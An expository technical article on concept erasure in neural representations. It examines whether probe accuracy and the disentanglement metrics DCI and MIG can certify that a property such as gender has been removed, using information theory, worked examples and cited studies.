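# Do Probes and Disentanglement Metrics Certify That a Concept Has Been Removed from a Learned Representation?

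## What does it mean to remove a concept from a representation?

Concept erasure is a group of techniques in machine learning for deleting one property, such as a person's gender or race, from the internal data of a neural network while leaving the rest in place. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its internal activations, and computes its answer from them. That list is the input's representation, and each number in it is one latent dimension. Representations often hold properties that nobody asked the network to record. An engineer may want one of them gone because a hiring tool should not sort applicants by gender, say, or because a chatbot should no longer be able to explain how to make a poison. The property to be deleted is the concept. (Work on disentanglement, which scores how separately the latent dimensions encode known properties, calls it a factor.)

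Engineers usually judge the removal of a concept by a score, most often the accuracy of a probe, which is a predictor trained on the frozen representation to recover the concept. They would like a certificate of removal, meaning a justified upper limit on how well a stated class of predictors can recover the concept. Whether the usual scores provide such a certificate depends first on what "removed" means, and people use the word in at least four different ways.

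An experiment in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) raises the question of when a concept counts as removed. The researchers used Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender (the labels allow two values). They passed the biographies through BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018, and took one vector per biography from the last layer. Probes could predict gender from these vectors. The researchers then applied an erasure method that flattens the space along the directions a linear predictor relies on. Afterwards, their linear probes scored no more than 2% above the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender.

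### Four meanings of "removed"

On the strictest reading, removal means that the representation is statistically independent of the concept. In *MUtE*, Saillenfest (2026) requires vectors from women's biographies to have the same distribution as vectors from men's, so that no predictor of gender can beat the base rate. Saillenfest points out that independence alone is easy to achieve, because a function that maps every biography to the same vector satisfies it. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, therefore also ask that the erased vector keep as much other information as possible. Their guarantees assume that this other information is independent of the concept. In biographies, profession is correlated with gender, so no method can keep all the information about profession while removing all the information about gender.

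A weaker claim is guardedness, which means that no predictor in a specified family can use the representation to predict the concept better than by guessing from the concept's base rate. The best-known erasure methods are proven to achieve linear guardedness, where the family is linear predictors.

The remaining two claims concern the model's behaviour. Clean outputs means that someone who sees only the model's answers, here the predicted professions, learns nothing about gender from them. Non-use means that the model does not use gender to produce those answers.

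Independence implies guardedness for every family of predictors. It also means that the outputs contain no gender information and the later layers have none to use, provided that both are computed from the erased vector alone, because nothing computed from a vector can contain information that the vector lacks. But BERT computes a vector for every token at every layer, so gender information deleted from one vector can still reach the output through the others. To erase a concept from a whole network, *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) therefore edits the activations at every layer in turn.

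We can conclude much less from the weaker claims. Even when guardedness holds, a classifier's outputs can still reveal the concept, as Ravfogel and colleagues show with an example. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, with women's biographies in the upper right and lower left quadrants, men's in the other two, and equal numbers in each. The average vectors for women and men are the same, and a linear probe scored by log loss (the penalty for giving the true answer a low probability) does no better than predicting the base rate. But a classifier with four labels can give each quadrant its own label, which then reveals the gender. Using the real BERT vectors after erasure, they trained classifiers with four to eight labels to leak gender, and the labels revealed it almost entirely. This proves that a leak is possible, but does not show that an ordinary profession classifier has one. They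 also prove that, under some assumptions, the leak stays small for classifiers with only two labels.

Guardedness also does not imply that the model makes no use of the concept. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Amnesic Probing* that if a probe performs at random, the model cannot be using the information. Belrose and colleagues add that this holds only if the probe family is expressive enough relative to the model. A linear probe at chance does not meet that condition when several nonlinear layers go on to process the vector.

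Even if a model's outputs show no trace of a concept, its hidden states may still encode it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews evidence that hidden states hold much more information than next-token predictions show, including the correct answers to questions that the model gets wrong. The model could also still be using the concept, because the concept's effects on the outputs can cancel. Belrose and colleagues overlook this possibility when they treat mutual information between a model's outputs and a concept as a necessary condition for use. For example, a hiring model might raise women's scores for nursing posts and lower them for surgical ones, by equal amounts and over equal numbers of applications. Its pooled scores would look the same for both genders even though gender had affected every one of them.

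A model can also ignore a concept that is easy to read from its representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes leftover information from earlier processing that later computation never accesses. Elazar and colleagues found an example in BERT's last layer, where a linear probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. When they deleted the directions that such probes rely on, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. (When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, the deletion lowered accuracy by about a point, slightly more than deleting random directions did.) But deleting coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 94% to 62%, while deleting as many random directions lowered it by less than five points.

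Their method deleted too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the experiment for three grammatical properties. For two of them, random deletions of the same size did more damage than the targeted ones, so the damage was not evidence that the model used those properties. They found evidence of use again with LEACE, which deletes far fewer directions. Removing dependency labels (a word's grammatical relation to its governing word) lowered accuracy to 87%, while random deletion left it at 94%. They did not retest phrase boundaries. But deleting too much exaggerates use, so this fault does not undermine a finding of no effect.

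Finally, a model's outputs can reveal a concept that the model does not use. A model that names professions correctly without regard to gender will still answer "nurse" more often for women. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this imputation and gives its size. Suppose the rates at which a label applies to two groups differ by β. Given one random member of each group, someone who knows only their labels, and nothing about their representations, can correctly guess which is which with probability 1/2 + |β|/2. If 60% of the women and 20% of the men in a sample were nurses, that probability would be 0.70, against 0.50 by chance.

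### Information, and information within reach of a probe

Information theory puts a number on the first two claims. Write $Z$ for the concept and $X$ for the representation. The entropy of $Z$ measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\,\log_2 p(z)$$

For gender in a balanced sample it is exactly 1 bit. Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty which disappears once $X$ is known:

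$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X)$$

Here $H(Z \mid X)$ is the average entropy of $Z$ that remains once $X$ is known. Mutual information is zero exactly when $X$ and $Z$ are independent, so removal in the strictest sense means that $X$ and $Z$ share zero bits of information.

The trouble is that mutual information takes no account of effort. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. These have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, and they are useless to a reader without the key. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, each of which outputs a probability for every value of $Z$, and ask how well the best member of the family can do:

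$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Z)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X)$$

Here $f[X](Z)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the true value, and $\varnothing$ means that the predictor does not see the representation. The difference is the V-information from $X$ to $Z$. It equals mutual information when $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, and it is zero for every family $\mathcal{V}$ when $X$ and $Z$ are independent. Ravfogel and colleagues define guardedness as V-information below some small threshold ε.

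Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues observe in *Conditional probing* (2021) that this is what a probing experiment estimates when log loss is the score, and that the choice of family amounts to a hypothesis about how the network stores the property. Researchers disagree about which family to choose. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports the argument for simple probes, which is that a complex probe may pick up features that the network itself does not use. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue instead in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the best-performing probe, however complex, always gives the tightest estimate of the information present. A simple probe has advantages for studying how a network organises its knowledge, but the best-performing probe is the better choice for checking whether a concept is still there after an attempt to delete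 it.

The two quantities behave differently as data passes through a network. For any function $t$, mutual information obeys the data-processing inequality:

$$I(t(X);Z) \le I(X;Z)$$

Computation can lose Shannon information but cannot create it. Pimentel and colleagues therefore conclude that BERT's vectors, taken together, contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, because different sentences receive different vectors and one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors. Computation can, however, create V-information, as decryption and ordinary neural network layers do.

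The four-quadrant example shows how little computation this takes. If the coordinates are $a$ and $b$, women's biographies are those where $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, and a linear family has zero V-information about gender. Suppose the next layer computes $|a+b|$ and $|a-b|$, which four standard neurons can do. The first number is larger for every woman's biography and the second for every man's, so a linear probe separates them without error. Mutual information stays at 1 bit, while linear V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit. A linear probe's failure on one layer therefore doesn't show that a linear probe will fail on the next. V-information can also fall from one layer to the next. In ELMo, an older text encoder, Hewitt and colleagues used the same family of probes on both contextual layers and measured 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond what the input layer provides at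 the first, and 0.16 bits at the second.

### Why a failed probe shows less than a successful one

Suppose a probe $q$ has a log loss of $H_q(Z \mid X)$. Rearranging an identity from Pimentel and colleagues gives

$$I(X;Z) = \big[H(Z) - H_q(Z \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big]$$

The experiment measures the bracketed term. The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the gap between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. The tester cannot compute it because the true probabilities are unknown, but it is never negative, so the measured value is a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe that predicts well raises this bound, while one that predicts badly leaves it near zero. Mutual information is never negative anyway, so a bound near zero adds almost nothing, and the true value may lie anywhere up to $H(Z)$.

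How high a good probe raises the floor is easy to work out from its accuracy. Take balanced gender labels and a probe that is right 90% of the time. Once the probe has answered, the only open question is whether this answer is one of the wrong ones. That uncertainty is at most the entropy of a coin that lands on "wrong" one time in ten:

$$H(0.1) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

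The probe computed its answer from the representation, so by the data-processing inequality the representation holds at least as much information as the answer does:

$$I(X;Z) \ge 1 - H(0.1) \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

This is the two-valued case of Fano's inequality. An accuracy of 99% implies at least 0.92 bits of information, 75% implies at least 0.19, and 60% only 0.03. The bound rises slowly near chance and quickly near 100%. Going from 50% to 60% accuracy raises it by only 0.03 bits, while going from 90% to 99% raises it by about 0.39.

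The calculation requires the probe's accuracy on the whole population, which a test can only estimate. With 1,000 held-out biographies, an observed accuracy of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 88%, which would lower the floor to 0.47 bits. The calculation also assumes that men's and women's biographies are equally common. If nine in ten were men's, a probe could reach 90% by always predicting "man", and the floor would be zero.

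### What a certificate has to name

A certificate needs an upper limit, and one failed probe does not supply it. The failure of a whole family can, as long as the limit is on V-information for that family. Xu and colleagues prove the relevant bound. If the log-probabilities that predictors in the family assign stay between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the V-information in the population differs from its value on a sample of $n$ examples by at most

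$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_n + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures the family's capacity to fit noise. So the certificate must name the predictor class. Its upper limit covers that class and leaves stronger predictors free, which is the complaint that Simai and colleagues make about linear erasure. For the class of all predictors the capacity term need not shrink with more data, and the theorem then puts no useful limit on mutual information itself. The bound also assumes that the tester has found the best predictor in the class. For linear probes that is a routine computation. For neural networks a poor result may mean only that training went badly.

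The certificate should include the confidence level for the same reason, and it can add a lot to the bound. With 95% confidence, 10,000 examples and B = 5, which lets predictors assign probabilities as low as 0.7%, the second term alone is about 0.39 bits, while a balanced concept has only one bit. Actual errors are usually smaller than this worst-case bound, but measuring zero on a sample of that size does not prove that the true value is zero.

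Whether a concept counts as removed also depends on the data distribution. He et al. note that a linear probe fitted on the same data as a LEACE eraser performs at chance by construction, so the result gives no information about other data. Even on fresh data, the choice of population matters. They erased the presence of a chest tube from embeddings of chest X-rays used to diagnose a collapsed lung. Across all patients, an attacker with the erased embeddings was worse at detecting the tube than one with only the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the attacker with the erased embeddings could still detect the tube.

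A certificate of removal has to be limited to a specified layer and specified vectors in that layer, because the next layer may make unreadable information readable. Earlier layers can matter too. Elazar and colleagues deleted phrase-boundary information from BERT's last layer, but suspected that the model may have finished using it before then.

A claim that a concept has been removed must also state the baseline. The usual baseline is the best constant guess, which Belrose and colleagues call the trivial predictor. In Elazar and colleagues' experiments, a probe for named entities reached 93.5% accuracy, only 7.4 points above the 86.1% that a constant guess scores. If recipients will see a task label anyway, as in the X-ray case, the fairer baseline is how well the concept can be predicted from that label alone.

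## What do DCI and MIG say about a factor that has been removed?

Disentanglement metrics measure how neatly a representation sorts known factors into separate latent dimensions. In a representation of pictures of coloured shapes, for instance, one dimension might follow colour alone and another size alone. Colour could then be removed by deleting one dimension. A low score for colour does not prove that colour is gone, because it may still be spread across several dimensions.

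Researchers designed DCI and MIG to compare models on test data whose factors are known in advance, not to check whether a factor has been removed. One common test set, dSprites, has 737,280 images of simple figures that differ only in position, size, orientation and shape. Eastwood and Williams proposed the score now known as DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (2018), when researchers still judged such models mainly by looking at pictures. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced the mutual information gap, or MIG.

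### How testers compute the scores

Suppose the representation has $m$ dimensions, $x_1$ to $x_m$, and the test data have labels for $d$ factors, $z_1$ to $z_d$. To compute DCI, the tester trains one probe per factor to predict it from all $m$ dimensions, then measures how much each probe relies on each dimension. For a linear probe, this is the size of the dimension's coefficient. For a probe made of decision trees, it is how much the error falls when the trees split the data on that dimension. These numbers form a matrix $R$, where $R_{ij}$ is the importance of dimension $i$ for predicting factor $j$.

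Disentanglement comes from the rows. The tester converts row $i$ into shares that add up to 1 and computes their entropy, using logarithms to base $d$ so that the entropy is at most 1:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}, \qquad D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} p_{ij}\log_d p_{ij}$$

$D_i$ is 1 if dimension $i$ matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The disentanglement score is the average of the $D_i$, weighted by each dimension's share of the total importance in $R$.

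Completeness is computed from the columns in the same way, with logarithms to base $m$. A factor scores 1 if its probe relies on one dimension and 0 if it relies equally on all of them. The average again weights each factor by its total importance.

Informativeness measures how well the probes predict, and it doesn't involve $R$. Some papers report it as an error, as *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (Dang-Nhu, 2021) does, and others subtract the error from 1. Below, 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than a constant guess.

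MIG requires no probe. The tester estimates the mutual information between each factor and each single dimension, and takes the gap between the highest value and the second highest:

$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{1}{H(z_j)}\Big(I(x_{i_j};z_j) - \max_{i \neq i_j} I(x_i;z_j)\Big)$$

Here $i_j$ is the dimension with the most information about $z_j$. Dividing by the factor's entropy keeps every term between 0 and 1. Each term is the MIG of one factor, and it is high only if exactly one dimension is informative about that factor. SAP (separated attribute predictability) is a similar gap, but it replaces mutual information with the $R^2$ of a linear regression on one dimension, or with a classifier's accuracy if the factor is discrete.

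Testers usually estimate the mutual information by sorting values into bins. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses 20 bins and 10,000 data points. Many of the models they test add noise to their representations, so testers must also choose whether to score the average value of each dimension or the noisy values. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports MIG for both, and MIG is lower for the noisy values. A test of removal would have to score whichever version later layers or other people receive.

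### Four ways to store one concept, or not to

A small example shows how these scores relate to removal. Take a two-valued concept C and two other properties, A and B. All three are independent, and each is 0 or 1 equally often. Consider four representations, or codes, with two dimensions each:

- (C, A) stores the concept in one dimension and A in the other.
- (C, C) stores the concept twice.
- (A, A xor C) stores A, followed by a bit that is 1 when A and C differ.
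- (A, B) does not contain the concept at all.

The tester has labels for C and A but not for B. The DCI entries below give disentanglement, completeness, and informativeness for C, in that order. They assume unlimited data, equal importance for two equally useful dimensions, and zero importance where a probe can predict nothing.

| Code | Bits about C in the whole code | MIG for C | DCI with a linear probe | DCI with a tree probe |
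|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C, A) | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (C, C) | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| (A, A xor C) | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.31, 0.5, 1 |
| (A, B) | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

MIG for C is 0 in three of the codes, but C can be recovered exactly from two of those three. In (C, C), the gap is 0 because the two copies are equally informative. In (A, A xor C), a binary version of the four-quadrant example, neither bit alone gives any information about C, but the two together determine it. SAP, with $R^2$ as its score, has the same four values as MIG.

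Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, use the xor construction to argue that almost all existing metrics can miss information spread over several dimensions. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, had concluded that, of the five metrics they examined, only MIG is always high when a change in one factor changes only one dimension and always low otherwise. The code (C, A, A xor C) is a counterexample to the second part of this conclusion. Changing C changes two dimensions, yet MIG is 1 for both C and A.

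A high MIG, if estimated accurately, shows that a concept is still present. If the MIG for C is $g$, then some dimension holds at least $g \cdot H(C)$ bits about C, and so does the whole representation. But MIG can be low however much information about C remains, so a low value cannot certify removal.

Trained models can also have low MIG even when their factors are easy to recover. Mahon and colleagues trained β-VAE, an image model designed to produce disentangled representations, on 3D Shapes, which contains 480,000 images labelled with colours, size, shape and camera angle. The model's average MIG was 0.06, but a small neural network given all the dimensions of its representation predicted the factors with 99.8% accuracy.

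DCI's disentanglement score is no better as a guide to removal. With a linear probe it is 1 for all four codes. With a tree probe it is 1 for (C, A), which stores the concept openly, and also for (A, B), which does not store it. The lowest value belongs to (A, A xor C), and the calculation shows why. To predict C the trees must use both dimensions, so each gets an importance of 0.5 for C, while the first dimension also has an importance of 1 for A. The first dimension's row is therefore split into shares of 1/3 and 2/3, whose entropy is 0.92, so its own score is 0.08. The second dimension matters only for C and scores 1. The first has three quarters of the total importance:

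$$D = 0.75 \times 0.08 + 0.25 \times 1 \approx 0.31$$

The low score correctly describes the code, since the code's first dimension encodes two factors, but the score is unrelated to how much of C is left.

Completeness has the same limitation. It is 0 for (C, C) because the concept occupies two dimensions, and 1 for (A, B) because the only remaining factor occupies one.

Informativeness is the only one of these scores that bears on removal. With the tree probe, it is 1 for the three codes that contain C and 0 for the one that doesn't. But informativeness is a probe's score, and the linear probe fails on (A, A xor C), as it did on the four quadrants. The DCI scores from the linear probe are therefore exactly the same for this code, which determines C, as for the code without C.

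Boosted trees, the usual choice for DCI, can also fail to detect C in a code that fully determines it. For example, a code could consist of twenty bits chosen at random, except that the number of 1s is odd exactly when C is 1. Any nineteen of the bits are independent of C. Boosted trees combine many small trees that each make only a few splits in a row, so they could do no better than chance here with any amount of data, even though counting the 1s would reveal C.

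### What happens to the score when factors go missing

A disentanglement score need not fall when a representation loses a factor, as (A, B) shows. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) examined this question on a larger scale. They drew random factor values, built each representation from them with a fixed formula rather than a trained encoder, and computed the metrics on the result, usually with 1,000 samples. The contents of each representation are therefore known exactly, so any wrong score must come from the metric.

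They set four requirements for a metric. Correlations between factors should not affect its score. The score should be perfect if the representation captures everything that varies independently, and less than perfect otherwise. Extra dimensions should not change the score, and pure noise should score close to zero. No metric in their comparison met all four. They judge that DCI's disentanglement score fails the requirement about extra dimensions and partly meets the other three, while MIG fails the first three and partly meets the one about noise.

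The paper is inconsistent about missing factors. According to its summary figure, DCI's disentanglement score stays perfect even when a representation loses nine of ten factors. A proof in the appendix supports this. If no dimension helps to predict a lost factor, that factor's column in $R$ is close to zero, so the factor has almost no weight in the averages. Each surviving factor has its own dimension, so disentanglement and completeness both approach 1, and only informativeness falls. But according to the caption to the plot of this experiment, the disentanglement score declines steadily as independent factors are lost, and a later caption describes a roughly linear relation.

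The proof and the plot probably differ because they rely on different measures of importance. The proof requires the importances for a lost factor to be close to zero, as they are with Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. One passage in the appendix names Lasso as the probe, but elsewhere the paper describes the probe as tree-based. Standard software for tree ensembles, such as scikit-learn, rescales the importances to add up to 1 for each factor, however badly the trees predict it. A lost factor therefore has as much total importance as any other, and because the trees are fitting noise, they tend to spread it over all the dimensions.

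It is possible to work out what this would do to the score. Suppose $k$ of ten factors survive, each in a dimension of its own, and the trees divide the importance of every lost factor evenly among the $k$ dimensions. Each dimension then has importance 1 for its own factor and $1/k$ for each lost one. As shares of the row these are $k/10$ and $1/10$, and the disentanglement score comes to

$$D = \frac{k}{10}\log_{10}k$$

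The rescaled score is 0.86 with nine factors left, 0.35 with five and 0 with one. Without rescaling, the score is 1 in every case. So the proof and the caption can both be right, each for a different kind of probe, although Joshi and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

Results from trained models are consistent with this explanation. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (Estermann, Marks and Yanik, 2020) found that its first method consistently separated only the factors with the largest effect on the image. One such model scored 0.21 for DCI disentanglement and 0.20 for MIG when measured with a public library of metrics. A trained model may have other faults that lower its scores, so these scores do not prove that rescaling was responsible.

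Neither version of the score helps certify removal. Without rescaling, (A, B) and (C, A) both have perfect scores. With rescaling, the tree probe for C gives each dimension an importance of about 0.5 in both (A, B) and (A, A xor C). These two codes then have the same matrix $R$, and therefore the same disentanglement and completeness, although (A, B) contains no information about C and (A, A xor C) contains all of it.

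Sepliarskaia and colleagues found an early form of this problem in 2019. In their example, the first of two dimensions has importance 1 for the first factor and 0 for the second. The second dimension has importance 0.01 for the first factor and 0.09 for the second. The representation has almost lost the second factor, but its DCI disentanglement score is 0.957, because DCI weights each dimension by its total importance and the second dimension has a tenth of the first one's.

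Joshi and colleagues also report a failure that affects informativeness. They left out a factor that two others jointly determine, as current and resistance determine voltage. A representation that stores current and resistance still determines voltage exactly, because voltage is their product. But the scores were indistinguishable from those for losing an independent factor, even though the researchers describe the probe as nonlinear. They consider this penalty unfair because the representation has lost no information. Someone who wanted voltage removed could wrongly conclude from the same scores that it was gone.

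### Scores that change for other reasons

A single score means little, and comparing scores from before and after an erasure does not show whether information has gone either. The scores can change when the information stays the same, and they can even move in the wrong direction.

Mahon and colleagues give an example with images that vary in colour and shape. In their first representation, one dimension matches each factor 75% of the time and the other dimension is noise. In the second, the noise dimension instead matches shape 70% of the time. MIG for shape falls from 0.19 to 0.07, because the second-best dimension is now almost as informative about shape as the best. SAP, averaged over both factors, falls from 0.25 to 0.15. An engineer who relied on MIG would conclude that shape was disappearing, even though the second representation has an additional source of information about it.

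Mahon and colleagues include DCI among the metrics whose scores fall in this example, but they average disentanglement and completeness, and disentanglement alone rises. When importance is measured as accuracy above chance, disentanglement computed from their matrices rises from 0 to 0.17, while completeness drops from 1 to 0.50, which lowers the average.

Extra dimensions raise the disentanglement score without changing the information. Joshi and colleagues mixed five factors into every dimension of a representation and varied the number of dimensions. All five factors could always be recovered exactly, but the score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to about 0.80 with ten. Perhaps a probe with more dimensions available can use different ones for different factors, which would make each dimension appear important for fewer factors, but the researchers don't test this.

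Correlated factors lower MIG in a similar way. In Joshi and colleagues' tests with five or more factors, MIG fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as they raised the correlations between factors to 0.99, although every factor kept its own dimension. This is a serious defect for concept erasure, because the concepts people want removed are usually correlated with others. Suppose a representation of biographies stores gender in one dimension and a two-valued profession in another, and that the profession matches gender 90% of the time. The profession dimension holds 0.53 bits of information about gender, so MIG for gender is 0.47 even though nobody has removed anything.

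A nonlinear scale can have the same effect on SAP. Sepliarskaia and colleagues store each factor as its fifteenth power, which anyone can undo, and SAP is 0.32. They also describe a representation with the dimensions $z_1$, $z_1^{25}+z_2^{25}$ and $z_2$, and report a SAP of 0.98 for it, although its middle dimension mixes both factors. (Calculating the $R^2$ values directly gives about 0.90, which is still high.)

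Finally, noise can raise a score. Joshi and colleagues scored random representations that had no connection to the factors. When the number of dimensions was large relative to the number of samples, DCI's disentanglement score and MIG both rose moderately above zero. They attribute the rise in DCI to Lasso, which picks out a few dimensions by chance, and a dimension picked for only one factor looks well disentangled. The effect was much larger for MCC, which pairs each factor with one dimension and averages the correlations. MCC reached 0.83 with half as many dimensions as samples. A tester who used such a score to check for removal would wrongly conclude that a removed factor was still present. Prediction on held-out data avoids this problem, and the $R^2$ of their probes stayed near zero throughout. This is another reason to prefer informativeness to the rest of DCI.

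### What the metrics are good for

DCI and MIG can still be good measures of arrangement. In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues count DCI disentanglement as reliable when the factors are independent and the representation has as many dimensions as there are factors. They find that the score needs about 500 samples to stabilize, and they advise testers to score a random representation of the same size for comparison. Test sets such as dSprites can meet the checklist's conditions, but BERT falls far short because it has 768 dimensions, correlated concepts and no complete list of factors.

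Under suitable conditions, the scores measure properties that a probe of the whole representation cannot. (C, A) and (A, A xor C) contain the same information about C, but an engineer can delete or adjust C by changing one number and leave A alone only in (C, A). MIG and the tree-based version of DCI both reflect this difference. The two metrics also compensate for each other's weaknesses. *FAVAE* (2019) notes that MIG can be large when one dimension gathers all the information about every factor, and excludes such cases from its experiments. For this reason, Estermann and colleagues recommend reporting MIG with DCI disentanglement, which is lower when a dimension encodes several factors.

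There is modest evidence that the scores predict useful behaviour. Mahon and colleagues used the representations of six models on three datasets to test whether classifiers could recognise combinations of size and shape that were absent from training. Accuracy correlated with MIG at 0.57 and with DCI disentanglement at 0.46 across all three datasets, and at 0.80 and 0.47 on 3D Shapes alone. But the 3D Shapes correlations are based on only six models, and accuracy on the other two datasets was hardly ever above chance, so the pooled figures may partly reflect differences between datasets. Generalising well to new combinations of a concept also suggests, if anything, that a model has kept the concept.

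*DCI-ES* (2022) comes closest to adapting this kind of metric to measure recoverability. It extends DCI with measures of the representation's size and its explicitness, which depends on how powerful a probe must be to use the information. To measure explicitness, the tester trains probes of increasing capacity and plots prediction error against capacity. For C, the error would be low from the start with (C, A), start high with (A, A xor C) and drop once the probes can compute xor, and stay at chance with (A, B). The twenty-bit code would also stay at chance until the probes could count the ones, so a flat curve rules out recovery only by probes like those already tried.

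## Does it help to predict the factor from the remaining dimensions?

Deleting the dimensions that should hold the concept and training a probe on the rest is a more direct check than DCI or MIG. If the probe still predicts the concept, some of the information was stored elsewhere. The probe uses all the remaining dimensions together, so it can detect information that no single one of them contains.

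In the code (C, A, A xor C) from the previous section, a small neural network can recover C exactly after the first dimension is deleted, even though the code's MIG of 1 for C suggests that this dimension alone holds the concept. A linear probe on the other two dimensions would do no better than guessing, so the result depends on the probe. It also depends on which dimension is deleted, since deleting either of the others would leave the first, which is C itself.

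### Training a model so that the concept can be dropped

Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, chose in advance which dimensions would hold each sensitive attribute. Their Flexibly Fair VAE is a variational autoencoder, which compresses each input into a short code and learns to reconstruct the input from it. The code has a separate dimension $b_j$ for each sensitive attribute $a_j$ and a block $r$ for everything else, so that engineers can adapt one code to many tasks, ignoring gender in one and age in another. An engineer can ignore an attribute by deleting its dimension or replacing it with random noise, and can ignore a combination of attributes by deleting several dimensions.

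For an input $v$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(v \mid r,b) + \alpha \log p(a \mid b)\big] - \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(r,b)\,\Big\|\,q(r)\prod_j q(b_j)\Big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(r,b \mid v)\,\|\,p(r,b)\big)$$

The first term is high when the code allows accurate reconstruction, and the second is high when each $b_j$ predicts its own attribute. The third term penalises any statistical dependence between $r$ and the sensitive dimensions, or among the sensitive dimensions. The last term keeps the codes close to a simple fixed distribution. The weights α and γ scale the second and third terms.

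Independence between $r$ and $b$ does not by itself free $r$ of the attribute. Suppose $r$ and $b$ are independent fair coin flips, and $a$ is 1 only when both are 1. Then $r$ still holds 0.31 bits about $a$. For a single attribute, the chain rule for mutual information gives a limit:

$$I(r;a) \le I(r;b) + I(r;a \mid b) \le I(r;b) + H(a \mid b)$$

So whatever $b$ fails to explain about the attribute may remain in $r$. If $b$ predicts a balanced attribute with 95% accuracy, up to 0.29 bits could remain in $r$ even if $b$ and $r$ are independent. Raising α lowers this limit by making $b$ a better predictor. Consistent with this, Creager and colleagues found that a higher α made the attribute harder to recover from the rest of the code.

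They ran this subset test on a version of dSprites in which shape and horizontal position are correlated. After deleting the shape dimension, they trained a network with two hidden layers to predict shape from the remaining dimensions. For comparison, they trained a classifier to predict shape from the image's other true factors. The network's loss was slightly higher than the classifier's when α was 0, and it rose further as α increased.

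Creager and colleagues count a high loss as evidence of disentanglement. But if the code kept position intact, a good probe could match the classifier. The higher loss therefore means either that the code lost some information about the other factors or that the network failed to use it, and the loss alone doesn't show which. Their training procedure has a similar weakness, because it estimates the dependence between blocks with a classifier trained to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, which can fail even when the blocks are dependent.

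On real data, the Flexibly Fair VAE was tested only on whether predictions for one task were fair, measured by the gap between two groups in the rate of positive predictions. On the synthetic images, deleting the shape dimension almost closed this gap when the task was to predict position, while the comparison models never narrowed it by more than about 0.05. On statistics from 1,994 US neighbourhoods, the Flexibly Fair VAE generally predicted violent crime more accurately than the other models, but not for every combination of attributes. The three sensitive attributes were correlated in this dataset, so their dimensions could not all be perfect predictors and also be independent of one another. Results on photographs of celebrities were mixed, and the model never reached a small gap for people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses.

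For the photographs, the researchers trained their classifiers on the noisy codes. When they used the average codes instead, accuracy rose but the gap between groups became very large, probably because the noise had hidden information that was still in the averages. Someone who could encode the same photograph many times might be able to recover that information by averaging the noise away.

### Fair predictions from a code that keeps the concept

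A model can make fair predictions even though its representation still contains the sensitive attribute. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, studied this case using 12,600 models trained on seven image datasets whose factors are independent. For each model, they went through every pair of factors, using one as the prediction target and the other as the sensitive attribute. They deleted nothing from the representations, and the classifiers never saw labels for the sensitive attribute.

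Their unfairness score compares the overall distribution of predictions $\hat{y}$ with the distribution when the sensitive attribute $s$ has a fixed value:

$$\mathrm{unfairness} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} \mathrm{TV}\big(p(\hat{y}),\, p(\hat{y} \mid s)\big)$$

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The score is 0 when predictions are independent of the attribute. On five of the seven datasets, some representations scored as high as 15–25%.

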